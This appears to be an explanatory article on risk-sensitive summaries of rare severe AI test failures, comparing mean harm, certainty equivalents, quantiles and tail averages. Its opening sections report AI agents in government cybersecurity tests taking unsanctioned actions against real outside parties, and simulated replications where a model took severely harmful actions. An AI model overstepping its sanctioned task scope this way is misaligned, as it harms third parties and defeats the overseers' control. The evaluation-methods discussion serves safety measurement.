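# Summarising rare severe AI failures with certainty equivalents and other risk-sensitive measures

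## Why might average harm be a poor summary of rare severe failures?

Before an AI model goes into use, its developer, and sometimes a government institute, runs it many times on test tasks and looks at what goes wrong. Most runs end harmlessly, some contain a small failure and very few contain a severe one. Anyone comparing two models, or deciding whether to release one, will want to reduce these results to a single number, and the obvious choice is the average harm per run. Risk-sensitive measures are alternatives to the average that can give severe failures extra weight. One of them, the certainty equivalent, is the guaranteed amount of harm that an evaluator would judge exactly as bad as the model's uncertain harm. Economists, insurers and financial regulators have long used such measures for losses of money. They are harder to apply to AI tests, because severe failures seldom turn up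 and their size has no natural unit.

### From test runs to a harm distribution

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, disclosed that some AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 evaluation runs of seven models. A run is one complete trial of a model on a test task, from the prompt to the final output or action. The investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs and none in the other 112.

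The failures were spread very unevenly across the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in their 44 runs combined.

The actions also varied widely in severity. Most were part of a single sustained line of activity by one agent, and AISI (2026) identified one case as the most severe in a follow-up post. The most serious attempts failed, some less serious actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

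To turn such a record into a distribution, an evaluator has to say how much harm each run amounts to. Harm, written *h*, here means the size of the damage that a run causes or would cause, in units where 2 is twice as much damage as 1, and zero if nothing went wrong. The words "or would cause" carry a good deal of weight. If only actual damage counted, nearly every one of the 122 runs would score zero, although AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on human vigilance. An evaluator who wants the number to reflect that has to grade a failed attempt by what it would have done had nobody caught it, which is a judgement and may be a contestable one. (Whether the severity scores that raters hand out can serve as amounts of harm in this sense is a further problem.)

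The harm distribution lists the possible amounts of harm and the probability of each, always for a particular population of runs. In the 122 runs, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and opened access to the internet, and in a number of them a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The runs are therefore evidence about models under those conditions, but only weak evidence about ordinary use.

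The measured rate of severe failures depends heavily on the population chosen. Anthropic searched its own records after similar incidents, and a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run per 23,500 transcripts. A second scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found those again plus a fourth, single-run incident that the company already knew of, and nothing else as severe. That made seven runs, or about one per 69 million transcripts. The second rate is lower by a factor of nearly 3,000, although the models' conduct had not changed. Neither figure is the failure rate of any model, since the scans combined different models and quite different kinds of task.

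### What the failure rate and the mean leave out

The simplest summary is the failure rate, the share of runs in which something went wrong. For the AISI exercise it is 10 in 122, or 8.2%. By model, the rate is 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the rest.

A failure rate works well when the test defines how severe a failure is, because counting failures of about the same kind loses little information. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded whether each model carried out one defined type of attack. Anthropic similarly reported that Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials in one simulated replication, against roughly 30% for two newer models.

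The failure rate loses much more information when failures range from trivial to grave. For example, ten of AISI's 122 runs failed, a failure rate of 8.2% however severe the failures were. Mean harm, the probability-weighted average of *h*, does depend on severity. Using invented values, it is 0.08 if each failed run has harm 1, and ten times higher, 0.82, if each has harm 10.

Now suppose that nine of the ten runs have harm 1 and the last has harm 91. The total is still 100 and the mean still 0.82, the same as if all ten had been moderately bad. Mean harm depends on the total harm, not on how it is spread across the runs.

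Suppose model A causes harm of 1 in 1% of its runs, and model B causes harm of 100 in 0.01% of its runs. All their other runs are harmless.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Harm when it fails | 1 | 100 |
| Mean harm per run | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 |
| Expected failures in a million runs | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected total harm in a million runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |

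Model B fails a hundredth as often as model A, but the two have the same mean harm because B's failures are on average a hundred times as harmful. Many people would find B more worrying, yet neither failure rate nor mean harm ranks it as worse.

Model A becomes model B if each of A's failures, a sure harm of 1, is replaced with a gamble that has a 1% chance of harm 100 and a 99% chance of no harm. The gamble has a mean of 1, so the overall mean doesn't change. The chance of harm 100 in any run is then 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Economists call this kind of change a mean-preserving spread. Preferring A to B therefore amounts to preferring a sure harm of 1 to a 1% chance of harm 100.

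### Expected value and expected utility

Mean harm is an expected value, the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. In symbols, E[*h*] = Σ *pᵢhᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of the amount *hᵢ*.

Expected utility averages how good the person choosing judges each outcome to be, instead of averaging the raw amounts of harm. Outcomes are still weighted by their probabilities, so halving the chance of an outcome still halves its contribution. Any extra weight an outcome gets comes from how it is valued. With harms it is easier to count badness than goodness, so the formulas use a disutility function *D*, which is the negative of utility and rises with harm. Expected disutility is E[*D*(*h*)] = Σ *pᵢD*(*hᵢ*).

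Different choices of *D* give very different verdicts on the two models. In each row below, a harmless run counts as zero.

| How bad an amount of harm counts | Model A | Model B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any failure, whatever its size | 0.01 | 0.0001 | A is worse |
| The amount itself, *h* | 0.01 | 0.01 | Level |
| The square, *h*² | 0.01 | 1 | B is worse |
| 1 if *h* is at least 50, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | B is worse |

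The first row is the failure rate and the second is mean harm. An evaluator who ranks models by failure rate is still making a value judgement, that a harm of 100 is no worse than a harm of 1, which hardly anyone would defend.

The last row takes the same form as the measure in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. The paper defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world, and aims to estimate the probability that a yes-or-no detector will flag a catastrophe. This measure suits harms so bad that their exact size hardly matters. However, it ignores every failure below the catastrophe threshold, including all 10,000 of model A's failures in a million runs.

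Only expected squared harm, in the third row, counts every failure and gives large failures more than proportional weight. Its values are hard to interpret because they are in squared units of harm. The certainty equivalent converts them back into an amount of harm.

### The case for the mean

Mean harm has a better claim than its critics sometimes allow.

One advantage of average harm is that the expected harm of a whole deployment is the sum of the mean harms of its runs, even when failures come in clusters, as AISI's did. A developer who expects ten million runs of model A can multiply by its mean harm of 0.01 per run to get an expected total of 100,000, without knowing whether failures are correlated. Most nonlinear disutility functions lack this property, so the verdict can depend on whether the evaluator applies them to single runs or to the total harm.

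The difference between A and B also shrinks over many runs. If failures are independent, a million runs of model A will typically produce a total within about 100 of the expected 10,000, and a million runs of model B a total within about 1,000 of it. B's total is ten times as variable but still tends to be within about 10% of A's, so someone responsible for the total has little reason to care which model produced it. If B's failures instead tend to occur together, its total could vary much more, although the expected total would still be 10,000.

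The mean is also simple to calculate. Evaluators add up the observed harms and divide by the number of runs, and the result is right on average over repeated tests. They don't have to choose a curve that sets how much extra weight severe harms get, so two evaluators who agree on the amounts of harm will agree on the mean. With a measure that uses such a curve, they may disagree, and a developer could choose the curve that makes its own model look best.

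Another argument for using the mean is moral, and it seems to me the most serious. The mean gives each unit of harm the same weight, however many other people are harmed in the same event. Suppose one unit of harm is a day's work lost by one person. A hundred people each lose a day whether model B fails once or model A fails a hundred times, but B's failure harms them all at once. Counting B's one failure as worse than A's hundred treats a lost day as mattering more when ninety-nine other people lose theirs in the same event, which may be hard to justify to a person who lost a day.

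The mean does not neglect severe failures either. One failure of model B, with a harm of 100, raises the average as much as a hundred failures of model A, with a harm of 1 each. If a large incident also does damage beyond its direct victims, say by knocking out a service that others depend on, that damage is harm and belongs in *h*. An evaluator who thinks B's failures have such effects might put their harm at 150. B's mean harm is then 0.015 against A's 0.01, so the plain average already ranks B as worse. Adding a convex curve (one under which each further unit of harm counts for more than the last) to account for the same knock-on damage would count it twice.

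### What the case for extra weight has to establish

One common complaint about averages is about estimating the mean, not about using it as a summary. The Alignment Research Center points out that training a model for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare and very harmful events, and that even billions of samples may not contain such an event if it is improbable enough. A test of model B with 122 runs, the size of AISI's exercise, would show no failure about 99 times in 100. The measured mean would then be zero, although the true mean is 0.01. Correcting this error requires a better way of finding or predicting rare failures. Giving severe failures more weight, for example by squaring their harm, doesn't change the result of a test that observed none.

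The remaining disagreement is about value, and it can be expressed as how many failures of harm 1 an evaluator would accept to prevent one failure of harm 100. A defender of the mean would answer 100. Squaring harm gives 10,000, which many people would find too high. An evaluator who answers 300 is treating *D*(100) as 300 times *D*(1), which gives the larger failure three times the weight it has in the mean. Expected utility doesn't favour any of these answers, and it is also compatible with an answer of 50, which implies that 100 separate failures of harm 1 are worse than one failure of harm 100.

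So anyone who wants more than proportional weight needs a reason to go above 100 and a reason to stop at 300, or at whatever other number they choose. Those reasons must hold even when *h* includes all the knock-on damage and even if the probabilities were known exactly.

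## How does a certainty equivalent reduce a distribution of harms to one number?

The certainty equivalent (CE) turns an expected disutility back into an amount of harm. It is the sure amount whose disutility equals the expected disutility of the uncertain harm:

*D*(CE) = E[*D*(*h*)], so CE = *D*⁻¹(E[*D*(*h*)]).

Here *D*⁻¹, the inverse of *D*, turns a disutility back into the amount of harm that has it. As long as *D* is continuous and always rises with harm, there is exactly one such amount.

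Cont, Deguest and He (2011), in *Loss-based risk measures*, define the same quantity for financial losses. For example, they argue that only losses should count towards the risk of a clearing house, which guarantees trades, because it may have to cover a trader's losses but gets no share of the gains. Harm is one-sided in the same way, since no run can score below zero and offset a failure in another run.

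### The calculation

With *D*(*h*) = *h*², the calculation for the two models runs as follows.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transform each harm | 0 → 0, 1 → 1 | 0 → 0, 100 → 10,000 |
| Take the average | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 |
| Transform back | √0.01 = 0.1 | √1 = 1 |

An evaluator who squares harm thus judges a run of model A as bad as a sure harm of 0.1, and a run of model B as bad as a sure harm of 1. Taking the square root can't change which model ranks as worse, because a larger number has a larger root, but it does reduce the ratio between their scores. B's expected squared harm is a hundred times A's, while its CE is ten times A's.

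If every run causes the same harm, the CE equals that harm. When the harm is always 5, for example, the average of *h*² is 25 and its square root is 5. *Submodular risk measures* (2026) gives this property as the reason a certainty equivalent's input and output are on the same scale. The units of disutility don't affect the CE either. If an evaluator doubles *D* or adds a constant to it, the inverse function undoes the change.

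Economists call the gap between a certainty equivalent and the mean the risk premium. For model B it is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and evaluators can use it to check their choice of curve. In 10,000 runs, model B will on average fail once and cause harm of 100. An evaluator who squares harm and judges runs one at a time would consider a sure harm of 1 in each of those runs, 10,000 in total, just as bad. If that seems absurd, squaring is too steep a curve for single runs.

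### Why a convex curve raises the number

If *D* is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected disutility of an uncertain harm is at least the disutility of its mean: E[*D*(*h*)] ≥ *D*(E[*h*]). Since *D*⁻¹ is also increasing, applying it to both sides preserves their order and gives CE ≥ E[*h*].

With only two possible harms, a graph shows the reason. On a plot of *h*², a straight line connects the points for harm 0 and harm 100. The line's height at the mean of any mix of the two harms is the mix's expected disutility. At model B's mean of 0.01, the line has height 1, while the curve below it has height 0.0001. The curve reaches height 1 at *h* = 1, so the CE is 1. If *D* is concave, the line runs below the curve and the CE is below the mean. If *D* is a straight line, the CE equals the mean.

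*Jensen gaps and the decomposition principle* (2026) proves the converse using only distributions with two possible values: if the inequality holds for every distribution, the function must be convex. An evaluator who wants a certainty equivalent that never falls below mean harm, whatever the test results, must therefore choose a convex *D*.

Every strictly convex *D* also gives model B a higher CE than model A, because B's harm distribution is a mean-preserving spread of A's. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses the same comparison for accidents that may kill many people at once. It defines catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same mean, and catastrophe acceptance as preferring the more spread-out one. In expected-utility terms, catastrophe aversion corresponds to convex disutility and catastrophe acceptance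 to concave disutility.

### Which way the curve has to bend

Economists usually describe caution with a concave utility function. A concave disutility function describes a preference for risk instead, so the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a cautious evaluator's utility is concave in the outcome *x*, where *x* is the negative of harm *h*. Utility is then also concave in *h*, because replacing *x* with −*h* only reflects the graph from left to right. Disutility is the negative of utility, so it is convex in *h*. For example, the concave utility −*h*² corresponds to the convex disutility *h*². *New Jensen-type inequalities and their applications* (2020) treats losses as positive numbers, so it represents risk aversion by the convexity of the loss function.

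A disutility function that is concave in harm gives severe failures less weight relative to their harm. For example, if *D*(*h*) = √*h*, a failure of harm 100 has only ten times the disutility of a failure of harm 1. Model A's expected disutility is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and squaring this converts it back to harm, giving a CE of 0.0001. Model B's expected disutility is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, so its CE is 0.000001. B now looks a hundred times better than A. An evaluator who meant to penalise severe failures but programmed a square root by mistake would therefore favour the model that has them.

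Concave disutility is coherent, and in some surveys people's choices about accidental deaths fit it. But it does the opposite of what most people who ask for extra weight on severe failures want.

### Power disutility

Squares and square roots both belong to the power family, *D*(*h*) = *h*^*γ*, where the exponent *γ* (gamma) sets the curvature. The certainty equivalent is

CE = (E[*h*^*γ*])^(1/*γ*).

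If a model has only one size of failure, *h*, which occurs with probability *p*, the certainty equivalent simplifies to *h* × *p*^(1/*γ*). The table shows what different exponents imply.

| Exponent *γ* | Failures of harm 1 as bad as one of harm 100 | CE of model A | CE of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.24 | about 300 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
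| 5 | 10 billion | 0.40 | 15.8 |

An evaluator who sets the trade-off at 300 to one needs an exponent of only about 1.24 and rates B about 2.4 times as bad as A. As *γ* grows, *p*^(1/*γ*) approaches 1, so the CE approaches the size of the failure, however rare the failure is.

Model A's CE is also well above its mean, although none of its failures is severe. This is because any exponent above 1 gives very small harms almost no weight. A sure harm of 0.01 has a squared disutility of 0.0001, whereas a 1% chance of harm 1 has an expected squared disutility of 0.01, a hundred times as much. The sure harm would have to be 0.1 to have equal disutility. Under power disutility, a CE far above the mean therefore doesn't imply that a model has severe failures, since the gap may arise only because most runs are harmless and a few are not. Comparing one model's CE with another's is more informative than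 comparing it with the model's own mean.

### Exponential disutility

The other common family uses *D*(*h*) = exp(*θh*), where *θ* (theta) sets the curvature. Its certainty equivalent is

CE = (1/*θ*) ln E[exp(*θh*)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. Financial mathematicians call this the entropic risk measure. Ghisellini, in *Insurance policy value and Pareto-optimal retention*, writes the disutility of an insured loss *l* as *ρ*(exp(*l*/*ρ*) − 1), which gives the same CE because the extra constants cancel. He calls *ρ* the risk tolerance. It equals 1/*θ* and, unlike *θ*, it is an amount of loss, which makes it easier to interpret. A *θ* of 0.1 is a risk tolerance of 10 units of harm.

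To calculate the CE for model B with *θ* = 0.01, an evaluator starts with exp(0) = 1 for a harmless run and exp(1) = 2.718 for a failure. The average is 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 2.718 = 1.0001718. Its logarithm is 0.0001718, and dividing that by *θ* gives 0.0172. Repeating this for other values of *θ* gives the following results.

| *θ* | CE of model A | CE of model B | Share of B's average exponential due to its failures |
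|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0172 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 0.0103 | 0.293 | 1.5% |
| 0.0921 | 0.0105 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.0105 | 11.64 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.0111 | 53.9 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.0170 | 90.8 | over 99.9% |

Model A's CE stays close to the mean of 0.01 until *θ* is large, because an exponential curve is nearly straight while *θh* is small. Under the power family, by contrast, even model A's CE moved far from the mean. A CE far above the mean therefore indicates, under exponential disutility, failures that are large relative to the risk tolerance.

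The extremes of *θ* are familiar measures. As *θ* goes to zero the CE tends to the mean, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the sign of the parameter separates risk-averse from risk-seeking preferences. With *θ* at −0.01, for example, model B's CE is 0.0063, below its mean. In the other direction, *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) describes the measure as moving smoothly from the mean loss towards a soft maximum, with more and more weight on the samples that have high losses. (The same formula is also the answer to a different problem, that of allowing for errors in the test distribution, which bears on how to justify a value of *θ*.)

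Patel, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information*, used the exponential form to summarise a large set of simulated runs in which severe failures are rare, a task close to that of an AI evaluator. They compared ways for a spacecraft to choose a landing site when the rocks and slopes become visible only late in the descent. They tested each strategy on 1,000 simulated grids and reported the mean, first percentile and CE of its landing scores. Higher values of their outcome *v* are better, so their formula, −(1/*β*) ln of the average of exp(−*βv*), has minus signs. Substituting *h* = −*v* turns it into the formula for harm, with *β* in place of *θ*.

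Patel and colleagues set *β* at 0.5, and the site scores on their initial map ran from −10 to 10. A fall from the top score to the bottom multiplies the exponential penalty by exp(10), about 22,000. Model B's failure raises the penalty by the same factor when *θ* is 0.1. Strategies that allowed for risk when choosing a site did better on the CE than strategies that used mean scores, as expected, because some of them maximised a version of the same formula. Their improvement in the first percentile is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the choice of *β*-weighted average used to evaluate the results.

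### When one failure takes over the result

Model B's CE rises from 0.0172 to 11.64 as *θ* increases from 0.01 to 0.1, with most of the increase near the upper end. A short derivation shows where to expect the steep part of the rise.

With a single size of failure, the average inside the logarithm has two parts:

E[exp(*θh*)] = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × exp(*θh*).

The harmless runs contribute 1 − *p*, which is almost exactly 1 when failures are rare. The failures contribute *p* × exp(*θh*). The two contributions are about equal when exp(*θh*) = 1/*p*, which means

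*θ* = ln(1/*p*) / *h*.

This is ln(10,000)/100 = 0.092 for model B and ln(100)/1 = 4.6 for model A, about fifty times as high. Mild failures barely change the result, because their exponentials are also close to 1.

The CE responds very differently to the failure rate on either side of this value. Well below it, the average is only slightly above 1, and since ln(1 + *x*) is close to *x* for small *x*, the CE is about (*p*/*θ*)(exp(*θh*) − 1), which is proportional to *p*, as the mean is. With *θ* at 0.01, cutting model B's failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 reduces its CE tenfold, from 0.0172 to 0.0017.

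When *θ* is well above this value, the harmless runs hardly matter and the CE is about *h* − ln(1/*p*)/*θ*, which is the full size of the failure minus a discount for its rarity. The discount grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so with *θ* at 0.2, the same tenfold cut in the failure rate lowers the CE only from 54 to 42. A developer therefore gets little credit for making a severe failure rarer and much more for making it smaller.

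The rule gives a crossover value of *θ*, but failures get extra weight well below that value. At *θ* = 0.05, failures account for only 1.5% of the average exponential, yet the CE is already 29 times the mean. An evaluator who wants modest extra weight for failures like model B's should therefore keep *θ* far below 0.092. The crossover value also depends much more on the size of the failure than on its probability. Doubling *h* halves it, while making the failure a hundred times rarer raises it only from 0.092 to 0.138.

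### Why mean plus variance is not a safe shortcut

Textbooks often approximate a certainty equivalent from the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The approximation goes back to Kenneth Arrow and to Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. In terms of harm it is

CE ≈ *m* + ½ × [*D*″(*m*)/*D*′(*m*)] × variance,

where *m* is mean harm, *D*′ is the slope of the disutility function and *D*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The ratio in square brackets is the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion. It equals *θ* for exponential disutility and (*γ* − 1)/*m* for power disutility.

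The formula comes from approximating *D* near the mean, *m*, on both sides of *D*(CE) = E[*D*(*h*)]. A straight-line approximation turns the left side into *D*(*m*) + (CE − *m*)*D*′(*m*). The right side also keeps the quadratic term and becomes *D*(*m*) + ½*D*″(*m*) × variance. Setting the two equal and solving for CE gives the formula.

The formula works well for model A. The variance is 0.0099, so with *θ* at 0.1 the formula gives 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.0099 = 0.0105, which is correct to three significant figures. Model B's variance is almost exactly 1, so the formula gives 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06. The true value is 11.64, nearly 200 times as high.

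The error comes from the terms the approximation leaves out. For a harm of 100 and *θ* of 0.1, the disutility is exp(10), or about 22,026. Its series expansion begins 1 + 10 + 50 + 167, and the terms keep growing until the tenth power. An approximation that stops at the squared term gives 61 instead of 22,026.

Rarity doesn't help, although it makes the variance small. Ewald (2026), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, proves this for a loss of fixed size whose probability shrinks towards zero. The variance vanishes, but the relative error of the approximate risk premium generally does not. Under exponential utility the approximation is always too low, and Ewald derives the limit of the ratio between the true premium and the approximate one:

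2(exp(*θh*) − 1 − *θh*) / (*θh*)².

The limiting ratio is 1.44 when *θh* is 1 and about 440 when *θh* is 10. Model B's ratio is 1.44 when *θ* is 0.01 and about 233 when *θ* is 0.1. The ratio of 233 is below the limit of 440 because B's failures are not rare enough for the limiting formula to hold when *θ* is 0.1.

Economists warn that the approximation is for small risks (Watt and Gunby, 2021, *A new approximation for the risk premium with large risks*). *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) explains that "small" here means a small variance combined with a probability of one, so the risk is slight but always present, rather than improbable. Ewald describes a sounder derivation by the economist Christian Gollier that scales down the size of every possible loss and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In that case the approximation becomes exact. A rare severe failure is the opposite case,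 because its probability is tiny and its size stays the same.

Losses don't need to be small if utility is exponential and outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Patel and colleagues note that the formula is exact in that case. But test harms are far from normally distributed when nearly all of them are zero.

Under power disutility, the shortcut can instead overestimate the CE. With *γ* at 2, the Arrow-Pratt measure at model B's mean is 1/0.01 = 100, so the approximate CE is 0.01 + 50 × 1, or about 50, while the true value is about 1. The error arises because the mean is so close to zero that the curvature there poorly represents the curve as a whole.

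Estimating the variance more carefully would not fix the shortcut either. Consider an invented model that causes harm of 50 in one run in 10,000 and harm of 150 in one run in 30,000. Its mean harm of 0.01 and variance of almost exactly 1 are the same as model B's, so any formula based only on those two numbers gives both models the same score. With *θ* at 0.1, however, its CE is 47, about four times B's. Calculating the CE in full takes a line or two of code, so there is little reason to approximate it.

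### Units of harm and sure additions

The two families behave differently when evaluators change the units. Suppose an evaluator switches from days of lost work to hours, at eight hours to the day. Model B's failure becomes a harm of 800 hours. With *γ* at 2, the model's CE under power disutility goes from 1 day to 8 hours, which is the same amount of harm. Power disutility always scales in this way, because raising the harms to a power and then taking the matching root preserves any common factor. Cont and colleagues note that it gives the only loss certainty equivalent with this property.

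With exponential disutility, the evaluator also has to divide *θ* by eight, from 0.1 to 0.0125. Leaving it at 0.1 would give a CE of 708 hours, or 88 days, for a model whose CE was 11.64 days before the switch. A published value of *θ* can't be interpreted unless the unit of harm is published with it. This mistake is harder to make if the evaluator states the risk tolerance instead, as "10 days of lost work".

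An advantage of exponential disutility is that a certain extra harm raises the CE by exactly the amount of that harm. If every run of model B caused an extra harm of 1, its exponential CE would rise from 11.64 to 12.64, while its power CE with *γ* at 2 would rise only from 1 to 1.42. Cont and colleagues report that only exponential disutility and the plain mean have this property. An evaluator who uses a power curve therefore has to define zero harm carefully, since moving the zero point changes the comparison between models.

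Ghisellini gives a related argument for the exponential form. Two separate policies on independent risks give the same cover as one joint policy, so a rational buyer should expect the joint premium to equal the sum of the separate ones. He shows that if each premium equals the certainty equivalent of the loss it covers, only linear and exponential disutility satisfy this.

These properties make the exponential form convenient, but its curve rises very steeply. A power curve with *γ* of about 1.24 and an exponential curve with *θ* of about 0.019 both fit the earlier evaluator, who would accept 300 failures of harm 1 to prevent one failure of harm 100. To prevent one failure of harm 1,000, the same evaluator would accept about 5,200 failures of harm 1 under the power curve and about 11 billion under the exponential curve. To choose between the curves, the evaluator also has to say how bad a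 much larger failure would be, and very few people will have a settled view about that.

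## How does it differ from a quantile, a tail average and the worst case?

Evaluators who are unsure about the shape of the curve can use a measure that doesn't depend on it. Financial risk managers, for example, often summarise losses by looking only at the bad end of the distribution. With this approach, the evaluator chooses which runs to look at, and the result is already in units of harm.

### Measures that need a cut-off instead of a curve

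A quantile is the level of harm that a given share of runs stay at or below. If an evaluator sorts 1,000 runs from least to most harmful, the 99.9% quantile is the harm in the 999th run. People in finance call it value at risk.

The tail average is the mean harm in a stated worst fraction of runs. For the worst 0.1% of 10,000 runs, the evaluator averages the ten most harmful. It is also called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). In *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, Holland and Tanabe (2023) call it perhaps the best-known alternative to the mean in machine learning. The worst case is the largest harm that can occur.

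| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 0 |
| Tail average, worst 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tail average, worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |
| Power CE, *γ* = 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Exponential CE, *θ* = 0.1 | 0.0105 | 11.64 |

Model B looks safer than model A at the 99.9% quantile, where B scores 0 and A scores 1. B fails in only 0.01% of its runs, so all its failures lie beyond the cut-off, and its score would still be 0 if each failure had a harm of a million. A developer could improve A's score from 1 to 0 by making its failures a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse. The ranking reverses at the 99.995% quantile, where A scores 1 and B scores 100.

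The worst case has the opposite fault, because it ignores probability. A model that caused harm of 100 in half its runs would score 100, the same as model B. If every model could conceivably cause some very large harm, the worst case would be equally bad for all of them.

### When the tail average is only the mean again

The tail average looks like a sensible compromise, but over the worst 5% of runs it gives A and B the same score. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* and the evaluator averages over a worst fraction *α* that is at least as large as *p*. That fraction then contains every failure, and harmless runs fill the rest of it. All the harm is inside, so

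tail average = E[*h*] / *α*, if *p* ≤ *α*.

This tail average is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for both models. Dividing every model's mean harm by 0.05 doesn't change the order of the models, so ranking them by this tail average is the same as ranking them by mean harm.

The same happens for every fraction down to 1%, which is model A's failure rate. Below that, A's worst runs are all failures of harm 1, so its tail average stays at 1. B's tail average keeps rising as the fraction shrinks, until it reaches 100 at 0.01%. Holland and Tanabe mention a related case in training, where the tail-average objective becomes the ordinary error rate if every loss is either 0 or 1.

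So the fraction has to be smaller than at least one model's failure rate, which evaluators may not know until they have run the test. In AISI's exercise of 122 runs, the worst 10% is about 12 runs and includes all ten failures. With the invented severities used earlier, the tail average is 8.2 both when every failure has harm 10 and when nine have harm 1 and one has harm 91. Over the worst 5%, about six runs, the tail averages are 10 and 15.8 respectively.

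Even with a small enough fraction, the tail average weights all runs in the tail equally. The invented model with rare harms of 50 and rarer harms of 150 has the same tail average as model B, 10 over the worst 0.1% of runs, although its exponential CE is about four times model B's. The tail average also ignores everything outside the tail. If model A's failure rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, the average harm in its worst 0.1% of runs would still be 1.

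The tail average is also easy to miscalculate in code. Textbooks often define it as the mean of all harms at or above the quantile, which is correct only if the harm distribution is continuous. In most AI tests, nearly all runs have zero harm. The 95% quantile is then zero, every run is at or above it, and the formula returns the overall mean of 0.01. Averaging only the harms strictly above the quantile gives 1 for A and 100 for B, which is the average size of a failure regardless of how often failures occur. Evaluators can avoid both errors by fixing the number of runs in the tail and averaging the harm over that many of the worst runs.

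### Coherence, and what it would mean for AI harm

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For a measure *ρ* applied to uncertain harms *X* and *Y*, they are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If *X* is never larger than *Y*, then *ρ*(*X*) ≤ *ρ*(*Y*) |
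| Subadditivity | *ρ*(*X* + *Y*) ≤ *ρ*(*X*) + *ρ*(*Y*) |
| Positive homogeneity | *ρ*(*kX*) = *kρ*(*X*) for any positive *k* |
| Translation invariance | *ρ*(*X* + *c*) = *ρ*(*X*) + *c* for any sure amount *c* |

The measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Subadditivity | Positive homogeneity | Translation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, tail average, worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
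| Quantile | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential CE (*θ* > 0) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Power CE (*γ* > 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Monotonicity requires that if one model never does more damage than another under the same conditions, it shouldn't get a worse score. This is hard to dispute for any kind of harm, but some plausible formulas violate it. One is the mean plus the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which Holland and Tanabe describe as the simplest way to penalise variable losses. A model that causes harm of 1 in every run scores 1. A model that causes harm of 1 in 80% of runs and no harm in the rest scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the less harmful model gets the worse score.

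Subadditivity matters to a bank because merging two portfolios then can't create risk that neither had before. The mathematicians Embrechts and Wang describe it as the key property that separates the tail average from the quantile. For an AI developer, *X* and *Y* might be two kinds of failure that separate teams test for. If each kind independently causes harm of 100 in 0.08% of runs, each team reports a 99.9% quantile of zero. But about 0.16% of runs contain at least one of the failures, so the quantile of the combined harm is 100. The tail average over the worst 0.1% of runs is 80 for each team and about 100 for the combined harm, which is less than the teams' total of 160.

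It is less clear that evaluators should want subadditivity when harms occur together. Suppose a developer puts model B into two products. If the products fail independently, the exponential CE of their total harm is 23.3 with *θ* at 0.1, exactly twice that of one product. If a shared flaw makes them always fail together, every failure has harm 200 and the CE is 107.9. A subadditive measure could never give the pair more than twice the value for one product. The tail average over the worst 0.1% is 20 in both cases, because that fraction still contains all the failures. Someone who worries about one flaw affecting every user at once may well prefer the CE of 107.9 to the tail average of 20.

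Positive homogeneity requires the score to double exactly when every harm value doubles, whether the units changed or the damage itself doubled. The exponential CE still works under a change of units if the evaluator also rescales *θ*. But an evaluator may think that twice the damage is more than twice as bad, which the axiom rules out. Power disutility is a middle position, because it satisfies the axiom and still gives large failures extra weight.

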